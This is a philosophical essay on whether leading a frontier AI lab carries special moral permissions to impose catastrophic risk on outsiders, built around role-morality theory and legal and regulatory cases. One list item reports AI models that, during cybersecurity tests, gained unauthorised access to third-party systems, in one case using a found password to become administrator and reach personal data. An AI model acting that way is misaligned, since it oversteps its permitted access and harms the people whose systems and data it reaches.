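# Whether leading a frontier AI lab can carry special moral permissions

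## What the leader of a frontier AI lab decides, and what a special permission would be

Role morality is the branch of ethics that deals with the duties and permissions people have because of their positions. A defence lawyer keeps a guilty client's secret, a soldier kills, and a tax official takes people's money without their consent. These acts would ordinarily be wrong, but many people think the position makes them permissible. Philosophers dispute this even for lawyers, whose profession has had centuries to work out its rules. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are new, and their leaders make decisions that may affect everyone alive. If those leaders may do things that nobody else may do, something about their position has to explain why.

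### Who decides, and what

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI systems at or near the limit of what any existing system can do. The American ones are roughly the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety pact of 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is included mainly as a chip supplier. The list leaves out Chinese labs, although *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) counts them among the handful that dominate the field.

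A lab leader is the chief executive of such a company, together with the few founders, directors or trustees who share its final decisions. Sam Altman leads OpenAI, Dario Amodei leads Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg leads Meta. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded, is a division of Google, so the parent company's executives may have the final say on its largest decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while a trust elects most of the board. In an interview that Angelo reports, Amodei remarked on the "randomness" of who ends up in charge of these companies.

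Leaders of frontier AI labs decide what to train, when to release it, what to disclose and when to stop. Deciding what to train includes dividing up the lab's computing power. Anthropic said in September 2026 that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). On release timing, the company told prospective investors that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models. Disclosure covers outside testers as well as the public. Around the start of September, Anthropic said it had not shared its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security organisations outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026).

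The leader's most unusual power is the power to stop. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They add that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, may already have made it inevitable. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The leader's authority to stop is also limited to their own lab, since, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, no lab can slow the others.

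### Roles, and the permissions they might carry

A role is a position with duties and powers that stay the same whoever holds it. If Altman left OpenAI, his successor would inherit the authority to approve a release but not Altman's judgment or reputation. A permission that belongs to the role therefore can't depend on the good character of the person who holds it.

A role obligation is something a person must do because of the role they hold. Michael Hardimon gave an influential account of such obligations in 1994. Simmons (2012), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, quotes Hardimon's definition, which says that the role's function determines what the obligation requires and that the obligation's "normative force flows from the role". Simmons thinks the claim about normative force is mistaken and, in the 1996 version of the same paper, defended the more usual voluntarist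 view that such obligations bind people because they took them on. Either view can explain how a job creates new duties. It is much harder to see how accepting a job could cancel what a person already owed to someone who had no part in the arrangement.

Every role also has a mandate, the purpose and limits it sets for its holder. *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell 2025) illustrates this with the case of Linda Keen, who headed Canada's nuclear safety regulator. In November 2007 a reactor at Chalk River was down for maintenance when inspectors learned that its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. Keen kept it shut, although hospitals around the world needed the isotopes it made for scans and cancer treatment. Keen put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times more than international standards tolerate, and held that the regulator had no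 authority to weigh the isotope shortage against it. Parliament, which did have that authority, passed emergency legislation to restart the reactor, and Keen soon lost the job. Russell thinks Keen was right, because a safety regulator who weighs everything is no longer doing the work the office exists for. A lab leader's mandate is much broader. Anthropic's legal form requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity".

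A role permission is a moral permission, created by a role, to do what would wrong someone if done outside the role. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) gives examples of permissions that professions claim. Lawyers claim permission to deceive, public officials to enforce unjust laws, and doctors to keep confidences when speaking up would prevent harm. But Applbaum concludes that institutions and the roles they create "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what morality otherwise forbids. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions, and leading a frontier AI lab would have to be one to carry such a permission.

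Outsiders matter most in judging such a claim. An outsider is someone affected by a role who neither holds it, nor is served by it, nor agreed to it. Russell retells a case from American legal ethics in which two lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, learned from their client Robert Garrow in 1973 where he had hidden the bodies of two murdered teenagers. They kept the secret for months while the parents appealed to them for news. A neighbour who knew and stayed silent would have wronged the parents badly. Whether the lawyers wronged them depends on whether defence counsel hold a role permission, and the parents, as outsiders, had never agreed to one. For a frontier lab, most of humanity are outsiders, most clearly those who have never opened a chatbot.

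A moral permission is easily confused with a legal right, an excuse or the mere power to act, all of which a leader may well have. Telling a grieving friend a cruel lie is usually legal, but it still wrongs the friend. An excuse reduces the blame for an act that was still wrong. A parent who forgets the school pick-up after two nights awake with a sick baby has a good excuse, but still owes the child an apology for the hour spent waiting in the rain. A permitted act isn't wrong, so it needs no excuse. Power is different again, since anyone with a neighbour's spare key is able to read the letters on the neighbour's table, whether or not doing so is permissible. Lab leaders plainly have the power to release a model and usually have the legal right. A leader who pleads that rivals forced the pace may be offering an excuse, which would reduce the blame without making the release permissible.

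### The acts that would need one

A leader needs a special permission for an act only if a private person who did the same thing would wrong somebody. No ordinary private person could train a frontier model, so the comparison needs an imaginary one, such as a rich recluse who has the same chips, staff and data as Anthropic but holds no office and has no charter. The recluse would wrong nobody by hiring engineers, charging for a product, turning a customer away or, in most cases, driving a competitor out of business, so the leader needs no special permission for these acts. If an act by the recluse would wrong someone, the leader needs either a justification open to anyone, like that of a passer-by who breaks a window to get a child out of a fire, or a role permission.

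Some defenders of professional roles would object that the role changes what the act is, so a private person could never do "the same thing". On this view, only an executioner can carry out a death sentence, and a private citizen who killed the same prisoner would be doing something else. Applbaum counts an argument of this kind, about the social construction of actions, among the arguments professionals use that are weaker than supposed. The test avoids the objection by describing each act in terms of what happens to the person affected, who faces the same danger whatever the title of the person causing it.

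On that test, these acts of a lab leader would need a special permission or some other defence:

- Exposing outsiders to catastrophic risk without their consent.
- Releasing a system that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models have already shown capabilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).
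- Running tests that are liable to spill over onto other people's property. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations, as Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports. In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, which bears on what went wrong inside the models and not on what the owners of those systems suffered.
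- Keeping quiet about a danger to the people it threatens, whether to protect a commercial secret or because publication might help attackers.
- Helping to concentrate power and wealth in a few hands, which Anthropic names as a possible effect of AI at scale. This is the least certain entry, since a private person who grows rich and influential by selling something useful does not obviously wrong anyone.

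The first item outweighs the rest. People impose risks on one another all the time without wronging anybody. A careful driver endangers pedestrians, but only slightly; most pedestrians impose the same risk when they travel by car; and an insurer pays if someone is hurt. None of this applies to a catastrophe from AI. Outsiders impose no comparable risk on the labs. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's admission that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Outsiders also had no chance to consent, whereas investors could read the warnings before they bought shares, which began trading on 19 November 2026 (*Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, Direct Message News, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*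 (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the company had little to say about the risks to outsiders.

### How large insiders think the risk is

The size of the risk is debatable, but people inside the labs acknowledge that it exists. The most formal acknowledgement is in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and gave about 90 of its roughly 300 pages to risk factors. In the central sentence, which ABC News prints in full, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers fail to put appropriate safeguards, oversight and security in place. Anthropic does not adopt these concerns as its own view in that sentence.

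It is unclear how much we can infer from that sentence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close and critical reading, Mowshowitz (2026) finds existential risk mentioned only briefly and "in the passive voice", and thinks the company played the danger down a good deal. But companies have to tell investors what could go wrong, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, so a long list of hazards is not in itself a confession. Two plainer admissions bear more directly on what a leader may do, because they concern the company's own conduct. Anthropic says that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its ability to build and check the matching safety measures, and that its existing safeguards "are incomplete".

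Individuals have been blunter. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon was describing colleagues' beliefs and gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems act on human goals and values), replied on 9 September that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. That estimate concerns future systems that might improve themselves; Hubinger rates the risk from existing models as low. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

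Nolan reported in October 2026 that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, with no time limit. Amodei had written in more general terms that January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called misalignment, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions, "a real risk with a measurable probability", but said that it was neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, and that the odds were good if people acted decisively. The worry extends beyond Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in the same week as Hubinger's post, and in July more than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter asking the US government for measures to deliberately slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI.

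These statements differ in the outcome they describe, the period they cover and the conditions attached, so averaging them would be meaningless. None of them measures how much a single lab adds to the danger, which is the part its leader would need permission for. Still, Keen would not run a reactor with a one-in-a-thousand risk of major failure, and both percentages are at least a hundred times higher and concern a far worse event. Some readers suspect that the warnings are salesmanship. Ortutay observes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, while Amodei insists that such warnings are bad for business. Whatever the motive, a leader who has publicly stated the danger can no longer use the common excuse of not having known about it.

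### Three conditions

Writers have put several conditions on roles of this kind, and three bear most on lab leaders. The role must belong to a settled institution, meaning an established practice whose rules are publicly known, stable and not controlled by whoever holds its roles. It must have public endorsement, meaning that the people subject to it, or bodies entitled to act for them, have authorised it. It must also have reflective acceptability, meaning that people would judge it acceptable after informed reflection. These conditions come from different writers (the last is Hardimon's), and no single author appears to state all three, so someone can accept one and reject another.

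## Three accounts of how a role changes what its holder may do

Even if defence counsel is a settled, endorsed and acceptable job, it is an open question how the job changes what a lawyer has to consider, such as a grieving family's need for news. Russell describes three models. In the balancing model, the job only adds considerations to weigh against the family's need. In the shielding model, it replaces ordinary morality with a code of its own. In the filtering model, which Russell argues for, it removes some ordinary considerations and leaves the rest in place. The choice of model matters for lab leaders because it affects how much they could properly ignore.

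### Chalk River and the buried bodies

Russell tests the models mainly on two cases, the Chalk River reactor and Robert Garrow's lawyers. Both are more complicated than their short versions, and some of the details affect the argument.

Linda Keen gave her account to a committee of the House of Commons of Canada on 29 January 2008, two weeks after the government removed her as president of the nuclear safety commission. She pointed out that the commission had never ordered the reactor to close. Its operator, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), extended the maintenance shutdown itself, and Keen insisted on the safety upgrades before a restart. She argued that the commission's mandate did not include isotopes, citing a government directive of 10 December that tried to add them and would have been unnecessary if they were already included. Within its mandate, the commission amended hospitals'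 licences in less than 24 hours so that they could use alternative isotopes, and offered to hear an application from AECL within a day instead of the usual 60. Keen accepted the emergency law that overruled her, telling the committee that "Parliament is supreme, period."

Her one-in-a-thousand figure, which referred to a fuel failure, is less reliable than it looks. AECL (2008) replied the same day that the international standard she cited does not exist for fuel failures, and that one in a thousand was only the assumed yearly chance of a severe earthquake. It said the fuel would fail only if the earthquake struck directly under the reactor, the power grid and the diesel and battery backups all went down, and the staff did nothing for about an hour. Even then, AECL said, the public would receive less than half the radiation of a diagnostic heart procedure. AECL was defending its own reactor,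 but if it was even roughly right, Keen's figure is a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe. That may make the case a better test of role morality, because the smaller the danger was, the more clearly the patients' needs outweighed it, and the stranger it seems that a conscientious official refused to count them.

Frank Armani described the other case more than thirty years later in a panel discussion, published as *The Buried Bodies Case* (Lerman, Armani and colleagues, 2007). He and Belge were defending Garrow on a separate murder charge. Armani said they went to look for the bodies mainly because one of the victims might still have been alive. The father of another victim worked at the courthouse and used to stop by Armani's office, and Armani would sneak out of the back door because "I couldn't trust myself with him". Armani had never read the profession's code of ethics. He relied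 on the oath he swore on joining the bar, which included a promise to keep clients' secrets. The lawyers tried to trade the location of the bodies for a plea deal, but the prosecutors refused, and the secret came out only when Garrow confessed on the witness stand in June 1974.

A grand jury then indicted Belge, but not Armani, under two public health laws, one on decent burial and the other on reporting deaths. The trial judge dismissed the indictment because the lawyer's duty of confidentiality protected Belge (Gale 1975, *People v. Belge*). The appeal judges agreed in *People v. Belge* (New York Appellate Division 1975), but added that attorney-client privilege was "not all-encompassing" and that lawyers must also observe "basic human standards of decency". They declined to decide the ethical questions. Belge therefore had a legal right to stay silent, but the rulings left open whether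 his silence wronged the parents.

### Balancing

On the balancing model, a role only gives its holder extra reasons for action. The holder weighs them against all the reasons that anybody else in the same position would have, and does what the stronger reasons support. Russell takes the clearest statement of this view from David Luban, a philosopher of legal ethics. For Luban, the weight of a role's demand depends on how well justified the institution is and how much the particular act matters to it. The rules of a role are therefore rules of thumb, and a lawyer who is thinking of breaking one should ask whether the damage to the institution's mission would outweigh the good achieved.

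Some invented numbers illustrate how this works at Chalk River. If the patients' need for isotopes has a weight of five in favour of restarting the reactor, and the earthquake danger has a weight of three against, Keen should have approved the restart. The House of Commons passed the emergency law unanimously, which suggests that the need did outweigh the danger. Gary Lunn, the minister responsible, reasoned in roughly this way when he accused her of a "lack of leadership".

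Russell thinks this verdict counts against the model, but a defender of balancing has a better reply than Russell allows. Parliament knew the facts and could act within days, which is a good reason for a regulator to leave the decision to Parliament. A balancer can therefore approve of what Keen did. It is harder for a balancer to approve of how she reasoned, because she held that isotopes had no place in her decision, while a balancer would have to weigh them before deciding to defer.

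Luban believes the lawyers were right to keep Garrow's secret, because the adversary system is well justified in criminal cases and depends on confidentiality. His critics reply that an anonymous call to the police would have done very little damage. Garrow might never have found out who made it, and one betrayal would hardly have destroyed clients' trust in lawyers generally. Keeping the secret, however, left the families waiting for months. If the lawyers were supposed to weigh everything, it seems they should have made the call. Luban later revised his view to treat role obligations as presumptions that only particularly strong reasons can defeat, though Russell doubts that this is still balancing.

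Gale's judgment is a real example of the method, and the result depended heavily on the charge. The judge weighed the client's constitutional right not to incriminate himself against "the trivia of a pseudo-criminal statute" and found the choice easy. The judge admitted that the court's work would have been "much more difficult" if the charge had been obstruction of justice.

### Applbaum and the executioner of Paris

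Russell also counts Applbaum as a balancer. Applbaum denies that roles can ordinarily "mint moral permissions", which is the most thorough challenge to anyone who claims a permission from their role. Applbaum imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone is selfish, and people sell each other worthless paintings, dump toxic waste near their neighbours and dodge their debts. In Roland, the same things happen to the same people, but nobody does them for personal gain. Each person has appointed a trustee who does the cheating and poisoning on their behalf, and the trustees are proud of how faithfully they serve their clients.

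The victims are no better off in Roland than in Badland. If Roland's trustees may do what Badland's cheats may not, then a promise to a client has cancelled an outsider's claim. Applbaum thinks no promise can do this, whether the person making it is "a contract killer or a contract liar".

Professionals usually answer that the whole system does good even if some of its parts look bad. For example, each lawyer argues one side and the truth is supposed to emerge, or each firm pursues its own profit and customers are supposed to benefit. Applbaum has two replies. First, someone has to show that the system works, which is a question of fact. Second, even if it works, it doesn't follow that each participant should reason in the narrow way it relies on. A society may be better off for containing many conflicting beliefs, but that gives nobody a good reason to adopt a false one. An institution can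 also be right to allow something that is wrong for a person to do.

*Professional Detachment* (Applbaum, 1995) uses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, as its test case. Louis XVI appointed Sanson, who later executed him and then the leaders of one revolutionary faction after another, always on behalf of whoever held power. The paper stages an argument between Sanson and a critic called Mercier. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Session 26: Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"*, lay out the steps of the argument.

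Sanson first appeals to the division of labour. The court decides who dies, and an executioner who acted on his own opinion of each sentence would be replacing the rule of law with his personal whims. Mercier answers that even if the law requires executions, it doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. When pressed, Sanson admits that he would kill an innocent person whom an authorised court had condemned. His cleverest argument is that if he refused the sentences he disagreed with, he would be personally approving every execution he did carry out, which would make him a hired assassin. Mercier replies that nobody is asking Sanson to kill anyone extra, and that he could kill fewer people.

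Sanson also claims that any number of angry citizens could have killed Robespierre, but that only he could execute him. This is the redescription argument, which is that a role changes what the act is. Applbaum answers that the old description still applies alongside the new one, so an execution is still a killing. A company that calls a broken promise the "nonperformance of a contract" has still broken its promise, and a lab that calls a release a product launch has still exposed people to whatever the product can do.

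This answer defeats redescription as a complete defence, but it does not settle whether the execution is wrong. Sanson can concede that an execution is a killing without conceding that this killing is wrong, since most people think that some killings are permissible. Applbaum also accepts that some violations of persons may be permissible, under conditions that depend on what the people harmed could reasonably accept.

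### Shielding

The shielding model is at the other extreme. Once a role is legitimate, its rules become a separate moral code, and reasons from outside the role no longer bear on what its holder should do. Tim Dare, a philosopher who defends a view of this kind for lawyers, calls it "the indirect approach". Ordinary morality helps to decide whether a society should have defence lawyers and what rules they should follow. The lawyer then follows those rules without reconsidering in each case whether they are justified.

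Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, gave an everyday example. When asked whether the prime minister is doing a good job, a cabinet minister has to say yes, an opposition spokesperson has to say no, and a civil servant has to decline to answer. Only a media commentator can say what they think, and Quinlan thought it silly to conclude that commentators are more moral than the others.

On this model, Keen and the lawyers acted rightly. The anonymous call would have been wrong, however little harm it did. A lawyer who dislikes a confidentiality rule may campaign to change it but must obey it in the meantime. Dare does limit what the code demands. A lawyer owes the client "mere-zeal", which means pursuing the client's legal rights, but not "hyper-zeal", which means pursuing whatever the client wants.

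A complete shield would block too much. If the parents' grief had no bearing on what Armani should do, then he slipped out of the back door merely because he was squeamish. Defenders of strong roles also tend to make exceptions when pressed. Quinlan thought that civil servants must still be honest and avoid hurting people gratuitously. Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a manager's responsibility is to increase profits, added that the manager must stay within "ethical custom". Russell points out that these limits come from outside the role, so anyone who accepts them has given up on a complete shield. *Moral Agency* (2025), a feature in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice, makes the same point for lawyers, whose professional standards it describes as "not a force field" against moral criticism.

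### Filtering

Russell's own model borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A first-order reason counts directly for or against doing something. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on other reasons. In Raz's example, a soldier called Jeremy receives an order to take a tradesman's van, and a friend gives him weighty reasons to refuse. Jeremy accepts that the friend may be right but says the decision isn't his to make because he is a subordinate. The order is a first-order reason to take the van and also a second-order reason to set aside the arguments against taking it. But Jeremy should refuse an order to torture the tradesman, because an order isn't a reason to set aside the reasons against torture.

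A role works as a filter when it excludes some reasons in this way and lets others through. In the Chalk River example, Keen's role removed the five points for isotopes from her decision and left the three points for safety, so the reactor stayed shut. The patients' needs were as important as before, and Parliament, unlike Keen, was free to act on them. A shielding theorist would reach the same verdict by applying the commission's rules without weighing any reasons.

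A filter can also be optional, as when a second-order permission allows the holder to disregard certain reasons but doesn't require it. Raz uses the idea to explain legal rights such as free speech, which covers even foolish or obnoxious remarks. People who make such remarks act within their rights, but others may still think badly of them for it. Russell says the same of a tobacco lobbyist who exploits all the latitude the job allows. Keen, by contrast, had to exclude isotopes from consideration, so nobody can fairly complain that she should have been more generous.

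The filtering model also explains why the lawyers' case was so hard. They had to work out what their filter excluded, and the professional code of the time was notoriously confusing. Later rules are clearer and contain an exception for preventing death or serious bodily harm, which Lerman and colleagues trace partly to this case. The exception wouldn't have applied to Garrow's victims, who were already dead. Armani eventually made a similar exception himself. Garrow escaped from prison after his conviction, and police found a hit list in his cell with both lawyers' names on it. Armani, who said of the threat to his family that "nothing goes before that," then told police how Garrow liked to hide during a manhunt, although he knew this from having been Garrow's lawyer.

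Applbaum rejects filtering because someone in a role is still a person and faces every reason a person faces. Luban worries that a lawyer with exclusionary reasons "need not think about moral issues at all". Russell answers that it takes moral judgment to work out which reasons a role excludes, as Armani and Belge found. Russell adds that people who enter a role commit themselves, as persons, to acting as it requires, so its demands are not foreign to them.

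This is a good answer to the charge of thoughtlessness but a weaker one to Applbaum's complaint on behalf of the victims. A commitment explains why Armani owed something to Garrow, but the parents of Garrow's victims had made no commitment to anyone, and Roland's trustees are just as committed to their clients. Russell needs something else to explain why an outsider's claim should give way, and proposes the legitimacy of the role. The article openly says little about how to establish that legitimacy.

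The two cases also differ in whether anyone else could act on the reasons that the filter removed. Parliament took up the isotope shortage within weeks, but nobody else could respond to the parents' grief because only the lawyers knew where the bodies were. Russell accepts that Keen's case might look different if lawmakers had been unable to act quickly. A filter seems easiest to defend when somebody else has the knowledge and authority to deal with the reasons it removes.

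### A release with a one-in-a-thousand risk

Suppose the leader of a frontier AI lab is about to approve a new model when the lab's testers report a one-in-a-thousand chance that releasing it will lead to mass casualties, say 100,000 deaths. Two more months of work would cut that chance to one in ten thousand. But a rival lab is a month behind, so waiting would give it the lead. Nobody outside the lab has seen the report.

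On the balancing model, the leader weighs every consideration for and against release. Releasing now means 100 expected deaths (a thousandth of 100,000) and waiting means ten, so the delay would save 90 lives on average. The people in danger never agreed to the risk, which also counts against release. The reasons for releasing now are two months of whatever good the model would do, the leader's duties to investors and staff, and any harm the rival might do with a lead. Luban would also ask how important the lab's mission is and how badly a two-month delay would damage it. One delay would probably do only a little damage, as with the anonymous call to the police.

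The balance of harms and benefits could still favour release, since the rival's model might be far more dangerous and going first might keep it off the market. But those facts would then provide most of the justification, and they would apply equally to the rich recluse who owned the same model and held no office. The leader would have a justification open to anyone, not a permission that comes from the role.

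A leader who relied on the shielding model would consult the rules of the role. If the lab's rules forbid releases with a risk above one in ten thousand, the leader has to wait, even if the rival wins. If the rules allow the release, the leader has done nothing wrong by approving it, and the people in danger can complain only about the rules. This gives a company document a great deal of moral authority. The rules might also require the leader to consider outsiders. Anthropic's legal form obliges it to consider the people its conduct affects, so a leader of Anthropic who followed the company's code would still have to think about the 100,000.

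Whether filtering permits a release depends on which reasons the leader may leave out. Keen's filter excluded the benefits of restarting the reactor so that she considered only safety. A leader who wants a permission to release needs the opposite filter, one that excludes the danger to outsiders but keeps the rival's progress. Russell defends Keen's filter partly on the ground that other decision-makers are liable to overlook nuclear safety, so someone should have the job of attending only to it. Commercial pressure already gives a lab leader plenty of reasons to overlook safety. A filter that excluded safety would remove the consideration that most needs someone assigned to protect it, and in this example Parliament could not consider it instead, because no one outside the lab knows about the danger.

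The other filters described so far offer the leader little help. Jeremy's orders don't cover torture, and a lawyer's duty of confidentiality has an exception for preventing deaths. The most promising precedent is Joseph Heath's theory of business ethics, which Russell regards as the best example of filtering in that field. Heath thinks that people in business may set aside many ordinary considerations, including fairness and compassion, because competition makes markets efficient. A manager may ruin a family-run competitor by slashing prices, but may not collude with rivals to keep prices high, because that would make the market less efficient. Heath's filter probably wouldn't exclude the danger either, because a sale that endangers outsiders' lives without compensating them is a textbook case of inefficiency.

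A leader could make the more modest claim that the role permits them to give the danger less weight without ignoring it. The legal theorist Stephen Perry has described reasons that change how much a consideration counts in this way. But even if the leader halved the weight of the danger, it would still count as 45 expected deaths against two months' delay, and the leader would have to say who had authorised the discount.

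A lab could also restrain itself by creating a role that really was like Keen's, the clearest example of a justified filter. It might appoint a safety officer with the power to block a release and forbid that officer to consider what competitors were doing. The rival's progress would then be as irrelevant to the officer as the isotope shortage was to Keen, and the officer would have to block the release until the extra work was done.

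### Why legitimacy matters

Shielding and filtering can help a leader only if the leader's role is legitimate, a status that gives the role's rules moral force even when they are imperfect. Russell treats legitimacy as all or nothing, unlike justification, which comes in degrees. An illegitimate role provides no shield and creates no second-order reasons to do the filtering. At most it adds some ordinary reasons to be weighed with the rest. That leaves only balancing, under which the leader is answerable to every reason, including the deaths of people who had nothing to do with the company.

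Legal ethics has moved in a similar direction. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes two generations of work. The first tended to agree with Applbaum that lawyers must justify what they do in ordinary moral terms. The second treats the lawyer's role as a problem of political philosophy and starts from the fact that citizens reasonably disagree about morality and religion. What a lawyer may do then depends partly on how a divided society can settle its disputes, so the institution's standing matters as well as the lawyer's conscience.

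Philosophers disagree about how high the threshold is. Some set it so high that perhaps no institution in history has met it. Russell sets it low enough that most existing institutions pass, and even the tobacco lobbyist's job qualifies. But even a low threshold gives a leader little, because a legitimate role can still have a narrow filter. Even if Jeremy's army is legitimate, he may not torture the owner of the van. A lab leader who runs a lawful company in a democracy might pass Russell's test but would still need a separate argument that the role's filter extends to the lives of outsiders.

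## Whether the position belongs to a settled institution

A defence lawyer who is unsure how far the duty of confidentiality extends can look up the rules. Other lawyers work under the same rules, and no lawyer can rewrite them when a case becomes awkward. If the leader of a frontier AI lab has a role permission to endanger outsiders, it should be possible to find its limits in a similar way.

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, John Rawls (1955) uses the word "practice" for an activity structured by a system of rules, which set up offices, moves, penalties and defences. Trials, parliaments and baseball are all practices. Some acts depend on such rules. Without the rules of baseball, a person could still run across a field but could not steal a base. The rules have to exist before the act, and the people taking part have to know them.

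Whether a position belongs to a settled institution affects how its holder can defend what they do. In one of Rawls's examples, a boy asks his father why a certain man is in jail, and the father answers that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the answer is that it protects the public. A judge has to answer the first question and a legislator the second. Similarly, a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood baseball. He can campaign for a four-strike rule, but he is then acting as a reformer, not as a batter. Anyone who defends an act by appealing to their role is in the judge's position, so they need an existing rule to point to.

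Rawls was defending utilitarianism, the view that consequences for everyone's welfare decide what is right, against the charge that it would justify hanging an innocent man to deter crime. He replied by asking who would have the authority to do it. He imagined an institution called "telishment", in which senior officials may frame an innocent person during a crime wave if they think it would benefit society. Nobody could be sure whether the officials were acting within their powers, or whether a convict was guilty or merely unlucky. Even if one such hanging did some good, an office with the power to order them almost certainly would not. Similarly, even if a lab leader is right that one dangerous release will do more good than harm, that doesn't show that anyone should hold an office with the power to make such releases on their own judgment.

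A settled practice makes a role's permissions definite enough to argue about, but it does not by itself make an act permissible. Tim Dare uses Rawls's idea to support the shielding model, but Russell finds Applbaum's objections to that use persuasive. Sanson's office was about as settled as an office can be, and that did not end the argument about whether he should have held it.

### Purpose, entry, enforcement and precedent

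An institution's purpose helps determine which considerations its officials may leave out. Keen could set the isotope shortage aside because her commission existed to keep nuclear facilities safe. Lab leaders share no purpose of this kind. Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' interests against those of humanity and of the people it affects. OpenAI's nonprofit parent exists to ensure that AI benefits everyone, while Google and Meta are ordinary companies that make many other products. A purpose as broad as benefiting humanity also excludes almost no considerations. It gives a leader a reason to consider the danger to outsiders, so it could hardly permit the leader to ignore that danger.

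Conditions of entry to a role let strangers trust whoever holds it. Lawyers have to qualify and take an oath, and their profession can expel them. Nobody needs a licence to run a frontier lab, and several lab heads got the job by founding the company.

Enforcement by other people matters because anyone who judges their own case can stretch a permission to cover whatever they want to do. Belge had to answer to a grand jury, a trial judge and an appeal court. The parents of one victim also filed an ethics complaint, which, Russell reports, a professional committee heard and rejected. Rosenbacke and colleagues find no such arrangement for frontier AI, where different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and nothing connects them. They add that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact".

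A settled institution also has a record of decided cases. Later lawyers could look to the ruling on Belge, but a lab leader who wonders whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass casualties is too high has no comparable ruling to consult.

### Who can remove a lab leader

The main labs have several legal forms. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. Anthropic's trust exists to protect the company's mission, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*. The trust can choose most of the directors, and a board ordinarily hires and fires the chief executive, so Amodei's job ultimately depends on the trust and not on the founders' votes.

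A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, describes a special "Class N" share that would let the foundation control the company's board even if it sold its entire 26% stake. But according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site that is highly critical of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation is less independent than its formal power suggests, and most of its directors would be overruling themselves if it ever had to overrule the company. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general.

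Google's management can replace the head of Google DeepMind as it can any other division head. Mark Zuckerberg holds a special class of shares that gives him most of the votes at Meta, so nobody can remove him against his will. Elon Musk has long had similar control of xAI's parent, SpaceX.

Some of these arrangements are also very new. OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. Grinstein (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, reported in June that OpenAI had taken its first formal step towards selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX would start trading within days. Anthropic followed in November. Rawls remarks that "blue-prints for a practice do not make a practice", since people must also have acted under the rules, and they have had little time to do so.

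In the best-known attempt to remove a lab leader, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened inside the company, and the directors may have been mistaken. But they had the formal authority to decide, and people without it reversed their decision. Keen's dismissal was arguably unjust, but it took effect, and everyone knew who had made the decision.

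### What the AI laws require

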